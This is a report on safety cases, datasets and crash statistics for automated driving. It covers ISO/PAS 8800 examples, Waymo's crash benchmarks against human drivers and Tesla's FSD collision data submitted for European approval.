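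All claims about SMIRK's performance, including its detection rates, rejection of other objects and braking, rest only on simulation. Claims about process, such as expert inspection of the requirements and the independence of the testers, have support outside the simulator. The argument also requires the test platform to represent the platform in use. This is trivially true of SMIRK, which runs only in the simulator, but it would be among the hardest steps to support for a real car.

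The claim that SMIRK rejects other objects is the weakest of these. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds. The test objects were plain shapes that all shared one simple radar signature, while a real road has deer, bins and posters of people. The researchers warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### A stop-sign requirement from hazard to road

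Hawkins (2025) wrote *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* for BSI, the British standards body. It applies the newer specification to a system that detects British road signs, and its main example, a requirement about stop signs, shows how the steps connect.

The hazard is that an automated car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, then use the number of signs the car will pass to calculate an acceptable chance of missing each one. The car's speed and braking determine how early it must see the sign. In the example, the camera system must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

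How the miss rate per sign relates to the miss rate per frame depends on how errors cluster. If each frame had a 5% chance of a miss and errors were independent, the chance of missing five frames in a row would be about 1 in 3 million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, and SMIRK's misses occurred in consecutive frames.

The engineers next turn the requirement into a target for the neural network. Hawkins uses a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network must reach it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. Because a network can get the same score with fewer errors of one kind and more of another, the engineers must also show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy the original requirements.

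The dataset must then contain every workable combination of those conditions. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that do not exist in Britain and checks that the camera is comparable. It finds too few images of heavy rain, so it makes more with generative AI.

This is a transfer between countries, and the checks described cover only part of it. Removing German signs does not add the British signs missing from the German data. British stop signs also usually stand on the left of the road and German ones on the right, but the example's data requirements do not cover this difference. Stop signs are an easy case because the two countries use almost the same design.

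Independent testers then build a separate test set with extra images of difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. The chosen model still scores 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. If the car might encounter thicker fog, the engineers can improve the model or restrict the design domain.

Hawkins's example ends there, without working through the monitoring of the system in use. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, suggest measures for this step. The researchers, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, propose tracking the model's performance and comparing the data it meets with the data it learned from. One of their suggested measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

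D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of condition i on the road and qᵢ is its share in the training data. If 10% of driving is in fog and 1% of training images show it, D is 0.14. If the shares match, D is 0.

The measure needs no labels, so a carmaker can calculate it from the first day. But it shows only that conditions have changed, not that the system is missing more signs. To measure misses, a carmaker could compare detections with a map of known stop signs and report missed signs per 1,000 miles, the unit used in the original requirement.

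### What counts as a dataset defect

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800, including completeness, representativeness and independence. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. A dataset lacks independence if developers put neighbouring video frames, or images of the same streets, in both the training and test sets. The researchers cite work on two well-known driving datasets whose test areas overlapped with their training areas. Models scored much lower when the areas were separated.

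Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using methods from other safety-critical industries to find defects before they cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, for example, reviewers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For "no", they might ask what would happen if the dataset contained no pedestrians at night.

Their paper proposes a framework but does not test whether it makes a system safer. Some of its sample requirements are also easier to check than to justify. One requires a dataset to have at least 10,000 labelled images, with a test to confirm that 9,999 would fail, but passing that test does not show that 10,000 are enough.

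### The same steps for an injury-prediction model

The method also applies to a crash-risk model, although such a model does not steer or brake. For the 2017 OnStar model, the main hazard is failing to identify a badly hurt person, who then goes to an ordinary hospital. A false alarm can tie up a helicopter that somebody else needs.

Its operational design domain would follow from its training data. The domain would cover cars and light trucks from model year 2000 onwards, in American crashes without a rollover, within the range of delta-V in that data. It would also have to specify how the car measures delta-V. For a safety performance function, the domain would be a class of road, a range of traffic volumes and a set of crash-reporting rules. An equation from Ohio would then be outside its domain on Florida's busiest roads.

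With the domain written down, known gaps in collision records become defects that a developer must correct or justify.

| Property | Defect in data used for injury models |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The federal CISS files leave out crashes in which no passenger vehicle was towed |
| Representativeness | Badly hurt older drivers are more likely to be missing from police and insurance files |
| Accuracy | Police often grade minor injuries as serious |
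| Relevance to the sensors | Investigators' estimates of delta-V were 20% lower than the cars' own recordings |
| Independence | Researchers revised the OnStar model after one set of Michigan crashes, then tested it on the same set |

A gap in the training data is a defect only if the system claims to cover the missing cases. Training data without rollovers are acceptable if the system makes no prediction after a rollover. The delta-V problem is harder to excuse. SMIRK requires training data to match the format of the car's own sensors, and checking that requirement would have revealed the problem before anyone fitted a model.

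An injury model could also have a check for unfamiliar inputs. For example, a check on the duration of the impact might have withheld D-Call Net's prediction for the unhurt driver who hit a crash absorber, and the dispatcher would then have followed the usual procedure. But the case of SMIRK's construction worker suggests that such a check could reject older people most often if they are rare in the training data.

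### When to refit

A safety case for such a model should state in advance what would make its developer act. The developer can detect some of these triggers without injury data. A new airbag sensor, a new generation of cars, entry into another country or a marked change in occupants' ages should prompt a review before anyone relies on the predictions again. A new edition of the injury scale or a new police reporting rule should also prompt one.

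Other triggers depend on results. If the predicted risks are uniformly too high, the developer only needs to recalibrate the model. If the ranking has worsened, or the errors are concentrated in one group, the developer needs to refit it. If the outcome now means something different, the developer must relabel the data before refitting, because otherwise the new model would learn from mixed definitions.

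Results arrive slowly, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a predicted risk of 20% is really 12.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a carmaker would need data on about 200 flagged people. In the second Michigan test, there were 112 flagged people in seven years of crashes. At that rate, one state would need more than 12 years, by which time many of the cars would have been scrapped. The carmaker would have to pool hospital records from many states, or act on changes in the inputs without waiting for proof of harm.

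### Models that run on a server

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements inside the vehicle and their interactions with elements outside it, but not the development of those outside elements. D-Call Net calculates injury risk after the car has sent its data, so the development of its model would fall outside the specification. The same model could fall inside it if it ran on the car's own computer as part of a safety-related system. A carmaker could therefore take a model out of scope by moving it, unchanged, to a server.

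ISO suggests using more specific guidance for elements outside the vehicle, or ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference where none exists. ISO/TS 4654 now covers injury prediction. Insurers' driving scores and the crash alarms in traffic control rooms are also outside the vehicle, but neither ISO document was written for them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI but does not apply most of them directly to vehicles. Instead, it requires the European Commission to take them into account when writing new technical rules for type approval, the official approval a vehicle design already needs before the manufacturer can sell it. One requirement is that data reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used. A carmaker adapting an AI model from another country would have to meet that requirement only once it appears in the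 vehicle rules.

The Act could apply more directly to some crash-risk models outside the vehicle. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and safety components used in managing road traffic. An injury model that guides ambulance dispatch, or a real-time crash predictor in a control room, might qualify. The list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. As passed, the Act applied its requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so their start date depends on the amended text.

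The United Nations has gone further on safety cases, though only for systems that do all the driving. Its vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for these systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The main duties, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), are that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and report on performance after launch.

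UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approval, and a companion Global Technical Regulation is for countries that write their own rules, including the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion regulation requires a safety case to demonstrate that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The manufacturer must test by simulation, on a track and on real roads, so evidence like SMIRK's would supply only one of the three kinds of test evidence required.

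The rules also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. For SMIRK, those limits would include the identical radar signatures and the empty scenery.

Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News expected it about a month after adoption, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure, which gives countries six months to object, so the regulation was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The companion text takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

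Neither text would cover SMIRK, which assists a driver, or the Tesla driver-assistance software that has a European exemption. They also would not cover an injury-prediction model, because it does no driving.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft set the standard for the systems it covers at a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley notes that the draft relied on safety assurance and did not state explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer must therefore decide how to measure how safely such a driver drives, and on which roads, before it can argue that its system is at least as safe.

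## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers, city by city

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market for driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. To compare its crash record with that of human drivers, researchers have to predict how many crashes people would have had on the same streets. They call this prediction a human benchmark. It is a simple crash-risk model whose inputs are place, type of road and type of vehicle. If the benchmark is 20% too high, Waymo's cars look safer relative to human drivers than they are, even if all of Waymo's crashes are recorded.

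### Building the benchmark

Waymo's method comes from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023). They divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2022 by the miles people drove that year in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They included only cars and light trucks and left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless service did not yet use.

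The human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet operator counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

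The researchers also have to allow for crashes that people never report. For injury crashes, they used Blincoe and colleagues' estimate that 32% go unreported, which raises the human rate by 47%. For damage-only crashes, they tried Blincoe and colleagues' estimate of 60%, which multiplies the count by 2.5, and another study's estimate of 84%, which multiplies it by more than 6. Any comparison that includes minor crashes depends mostly on which estimate the researchers choose, so Waymo's main figures cover injuries and airbag deployments.

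### Weighting by where the fleet drives

A county average is a poor benchmark for a taxi fleet, which spends much of its time in busy commercial districts. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted the human crash rate in each by the fleet's own mileage:

Benchmark = Σ (mₛ × λₛ) / Σ mₛ

Here mₛ is the number of miles the fleet drives in cell s, and λₛ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The county average is then 2.8 crashes per million miles, but the benchmark for a fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown is 4.8.

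The real adjustments were smaller. Depending on crash severity, they raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Phoenix's county. In Los Angeles, they ranged from a 7% cut to a 34% rise. Waymo added this weighting to its public figures in January 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

There is a good reason for the weighting, which usually makes Waymo look better, but it depends on knowing how much people drive in each cell. The federal traffic data have gaps for the smallest roads, so they could understate traffic in a cell full of small streets, which would make its crash rate look too high.

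Time of day also affects the benchmark. Chen and colleagues could adjust for it only in San Francisco, using 2016 mileage, and the adjustment changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. Waymo's public figures do not include this adjustment. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the share of its fleet's driving done overnight is about four times the average person's. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the published benchmark is probably a little too low in this respect.

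### When injuries are too few to count

Serious injuries are so rare that a new fleet has driven too few miles to compare its rate with other drivers'. At the human rate Waymo now uses, 0.21 per million miles, people would have had about one serious injury over the 6.1 million miles covered in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The paper used minor events instead, which are frequent enough to show moderate or large differences at that mileage.

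Another approach is to give every collision, real or simulated, a probability of serious injury and add the probabilities up. The probabilities come from curves fitted to past crashes or crash tests. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) quotes a widely used one for people in the front seats in a frontal crash:

P = (delta-V / 71)⁴

with delta-V in miles per hour. A hundred collisions at 10 mph add up to 0.04 expected injuries, and a hundred at 40 mph add up to 10. An engineer can therefore compare two versions of the software in simulation before either has hurt anyone.

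In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's researchers compare the system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. They compare the number of collisions and the number that carry a risk of serious injury. They note that data on minor injuries are scarcer and of lower quality, so the injury-risk curves for them are less developed.

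These curves are severity models like OnStar's, and this one is about as sensitive to errors in delta-V as OnStar's model is. The 2019 paper also says its curve predicts severe injury in one sentence and fatal injury in the next, which are very different outcomes. Taxi passengers also usually sit in the back.

### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating the human crashes missing from police files.

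The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those where a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They read the written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

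They counted 159 crashes, of which they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were driverless in 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The judgement about what to count matters enormously, as the published counts for Waymo's driverless cars show.

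| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All in the study | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row unfairly compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only those human drivers' crashes that police recorded. But a careless analyst would get this figure from the federal data.

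Coding errors are unlikely to explain Waymo's lower crash rate. To bring it up to the human rate, Teoh and colleagues would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside. They also compared their judgements with notes of police involvement in the federal records. Police were involved in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes, if anything. But their percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted, so the evidence does not clearly point that way. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below the human rate.

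### Four cities

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | All crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | None recorded |
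| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

Much of the apparent weakness of Waymo's San Francisco result probably comes from the human crash data. Californian police forces don't have to send damage-only crashes to the state database, and some send few or none. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco's data had the same mix as Phoenix's, the human rate would be about 4.4 and Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than that. This adjustment is somewhat too large, because Arizona's reporting threshold is lower ($300 of damage, against $1,000 in California). For injury crashes, which California requires police to report, Waymo's rate compared with the human rate is nearly the same in the three large cities.

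In Austin, Waymo's cars had two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the human rate, they would have had 1.9. The study therefore puts Waymo's rate 3% above the human rate, although IIHS's press release for the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate. A fleet with Waymo's average rate would have two or more crashes in that distance about one time in six.

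With more driving data, it is now fairly clear that Waymo's low injury-crash rate in Phoenix and San Francisco carried over to Austin, on the same kind of road. Waymo's own figures cover 21.1 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.25. That is about 11 crashes, compared with 68 at the benchmark rate.

### Which crashes fell

The rate ratio below is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one.

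| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

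The reduction is largest in crashes where the car controls the outcome, such as when it follows another vehicle, and smallest, among the common crash types, where someone else controls it. Waymo had three cyclist crashes, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate, which is too few to show much about whether it does better or worse than human drivers. It had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

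Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by hour, and they warn against reading these shares as risks. A fleet that does much more of its driving at night will have more of its crashes then, however well its sensors work in the dark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) presents Waymo's higher share as unexpected because some of the cars' sensors don't need light.

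Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes (31 of 64) were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Of the 31 crashes with an empty car, 6 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone inside. If the crashes with empty cars had involved such injuries as often as the others did, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Empty cars explain part of the injury result but not most of it. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%.

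Teoh and colleagues limit their result to the driverless vehicles they studied. It may not hold for other companies or for places Waymo enters later. They also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a person can.

### Why Waymo's own figure is 82%

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% below a benchmark of 3.77. The Institute's main figure is a smaller reduction, 68%, mainly because it covers all reportable crashes. For injury crashes, the Institute found a reduction of 81%. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo said the study validated the company's earlier analysis.

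The agreement is partly luck, however. These are the injury-crash rates per million miles from both sources:

| | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: human | Reduction | Waymo: own rate | Waymo: benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.36 | 82% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.75 | 78% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All areas | 0.28 | 1.51 | 81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

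Waymo's rates for its own cars are more than twice the Institute's because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues excluded cases such as one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain why Waymo's benchmark is higher than the Institute's human rate. Waymo's results in those two cities are less favourable to the company than the Institute's.

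In San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is five times the Institute's human rate. The correction for unreported crashes and the largest location weighting would together account for a factor of about 2.2. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of area. Waymo's method starts from the county, which is dense and has many injury crashes per mile, while the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The county better matches where Waymo's cars drove, at least for the years when they stayed mostly within the city.

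The choice has a large effect on the overall figure because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts. Outside San Francisco, the reduction is about 73%. If the correction for unreported injuries were dropped in every city, the overall reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's advantage remains large in both cases, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 82%.

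An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

There is still no result for deaths. At the Institute's human rate, 271 million miles of driving would include about six fatal crashes, which is too few to show a difference unless it is very large. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, though its researchers have prepared benchmarks for 50 urban areas (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*).

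### Freeways

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered an area closed for construction, and that one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

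This was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and had recalled almost 3,900 vehicles, according to TechSpot and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

No one could have predicted any of this from the published crash record, because both Waymo's comparison and the Institute's cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides the human benchmarks for one.

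Someone planning a freeway service could have cautiously guessed from Waymo's city record that the reduction in ordinary crashes would be smaller on freeways than in the city, assuming that each crash type's reduction held at higher speeds. Waymo's largest reductions are in crashes at intersections, where it had 15 with injuries and the benchmark predicts 404, and in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. All three types are rare on freeways. Without them, Waymo had about 150 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 460, a reduction of about two thirds. The remaining crashes include those between vehicles travelling in the same direction, where Waymo's advantage is smaller. In front-to-rear crashes with injuries, the reduction is 48%.

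To be 95% confident that a construction-zone failure happens less than once per million freeway miles, an operator needs about 3 million freeway miles without one. City miles count toward that total only if closed streets and closed freeway lanes are similar inputs to the software. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a layout, others are likely to as well. This seems to have happened in November, when several cars entered the same closure. The usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent, so they would understate the uncertainty here.

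A crash record from freeways might not have helped either. Waymo says the cars in the November incident hit nothing, so the incident would only add some crash-free miles to the record. The earlier recall was the better warning because it concerned the same mistake on the same kind of road.

### The federal reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The agency wanted the reports mainly for finding defects, and they are hard to use for measuring risk because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published enough mileage data.

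The records have other faults. Companies black out part or all of the written accounts. The injury grades do not match the KABCO scale that police use. The form does not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it advice.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This should remove much of the hand-sorting, but it does not account for crashes that people fail to report. Counts of minor crashes from before and after the change are also not comparable. The amendment removed the postcode field, which analysts need to match crashes with local benchmarks, but Waymo notes that the field came back in September 2025.

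Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles. They call their own method unsustainable, and the delay in their results supports that view. Their study covered crashes up to December 2024, and by the time they published it in July 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times the miles they had studied.

### Rules about behaviour

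NHTSA is also planning rules that do not depend on crash counts. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal in July 2026 that the agency would first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle should have, with tests to measure them. Officials hope to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can know for certain whether a vehicle passes.

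Most of the incidents behind the plan do not show up in a crash rate. Besides the construction zone incidents, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and self-driving cars have got in the way of emergency crews. A test for each situation would catch failures that have not yet hurt anyone. But test writers can only cover situations they think of, and a fixed list of tests can go out of date as companies move onto new roads. The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers, and has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

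### What insurers want to see

Insurers are not yet ready to price automated miles from crash rates alone. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American trade association of insurers, wants credible claims data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members rate those miles differently from human ones. Tesla's insurance business already rates them differently, scoring miles driven on its own software at 100.

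The request is reasonable because a lower crash rate may not reduce costs by the same proportion. A bump that scratches an ordinary car can break an expensive sensor on a robotaxi, and the Institute's researchers deliberately ignored that kind of damage when deciding which crashes to count.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison included only people driving recent car models. These are claims by other people against Waymo, so they show how often it had to pay for damage it caused, but leave out the cost of repairing its own cars.

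Outside researchers have less data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is about how to set insurance premiums when a fleet moves into conditions it has not driven in before. It had to estimate mileage by interpolating between the totals that Waymo announces from time to time.

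## Tesla's American collision statistics as evidence for approval in Europe

Waymo can compare its cars with local drivers each time it enters a new city. Tesla is extrapolating further, using collision statistics from North America as evidence that its driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is safe in Europe. A human driver has to supervise FSD, so its collision rate depends on the driver as well as the software. The drivers, the roads and the version of FSD are all different in Europe.

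Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page that the company says it shared with European regulators in April 2026, contains eight studies. It gives the number of events and miles behind most of its figures, so readers can check those calculations. Tesla provides less supporting data for its Safety Score.

### An exemption for new technology

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards, but in the EU manufacturers need type approval from a national vehicle authority before they can sell a car. UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems like Tesla's FSD, which does not meet several of its requirements. According to Traficom, Finland's transport agency, existing systems can steer for the driver, but the driver's hands must stay on the wheel except on motorways.

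Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other member states choose to recognise it. EU-wide approval requires a vote by all the member states. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that handled Tesla's application, says Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

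Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on all other roads. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even if the car had just warned the driver to pay attention. A fourth would let it corner harder than the regulation allows, and a fifth would let it exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

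Tesla's page compares FSD with people driving Teslas themselves. The obvious comparison for such an exemption is a driver-assistance system that complies with Regulation 171, but the page gives no collision rate for one.

### Collision rates with the software on and off

Tesla calls a collision major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and minor if none deploys but the car's velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars record these events by the same definition everywhere, so the figures are not affected by the differences in police reporting that distort many comparisons between places. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any time in the five seconds before it.

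The main measure is the incidence rate ratio (IRR), one group's event rate divided by another's. On urban collectors, the main streets within towns, cars using FSD had 162 major collisions in 422.6 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 6,275 in 8,258 million miles.

IRR = (162 / 422.6) / (6,275 / 8,258) = 0.383 / 0.760 = 0.50

FSD's rate was therefore half the manual rate. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

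| Road | FSD collisions | FSD rate | Manual rate | IRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.22–0.45 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.59 |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.79 |

For minor collisions, the ratios are 0.41 to 0.52. Tesla also compares FSD with its oldest cars, which have no active safety features, and gets ratios of 0.10 to 0.29 for major collisions. It argues that these cars resemble the average car on the road, which is over 12 years old. That comparison mixes the effect of FSD with the effect of a newer car, so it is weak evidence of whether turning on FSD makes a new Tesla safer.

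It was useful for Tesla to separate its figures by road type, because FSD drove 63% of its miles on highways, the safest roads, compared with 46% for manual driving. If Tesla had pooled all the roads, FSD's collision rate would have looked 61% lower than the manual rate. With the same mix of roads for both groups, it is 49% lower.

### What the ratios leave out

Other differences between the miles could matter just as much. Tesla says its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the complexity of the situation, such as roadworks and difficult turns. It acknowledges that these factors may influence when drivers switch FSD on, and that the ratios are associations rather than estimates of causal effect.

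An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety, and that one class of road has 0.5 major collisions per million easy miles and 2.5 per million hard miles. If 25% of manual miles are hard, the manual rate is 1.0 per million miles. If drivers mostly use FSD in easy conditions, so that only 5% of its miles are hard, its rate is 0.6. The ratio of FSD's rate to the manual rate is then 0.60, the same as Tesla's figure for local roads.

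In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman makes a similar objection to an earlier Tesla report on North America. He points to reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. He adds that people who pay for FSD may be safer drivers than those who don't, or may live in places with better roads. The main collision study on the evidence page does not address these differences. It also limits the FSD group to cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

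Koopman also criticises the five-second rule because the American federal reporting order uses 30 seconds and a surprised driver can take longer than five seconds to respond. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. The choice could noticeably affect the ratio. If 38 collisions happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD switched off, moving them from the manual total to FSD's would raise FSD's total by 10% but lower the manual total by only 0.3%.

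He also objects that some severe crashes destroy the equipment that reports them, so Tesla never receives the data. This objection is weaker, because the missing data would lower both groups' crash rates and would favour FSD only if data were lost more often with FSD on. Still, the loss makes the statistics least reliable for the worst crashes. Tesla's page gives no death rates, and the seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed its studies for Reuters said the company had no evidence for its claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes (Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026)).

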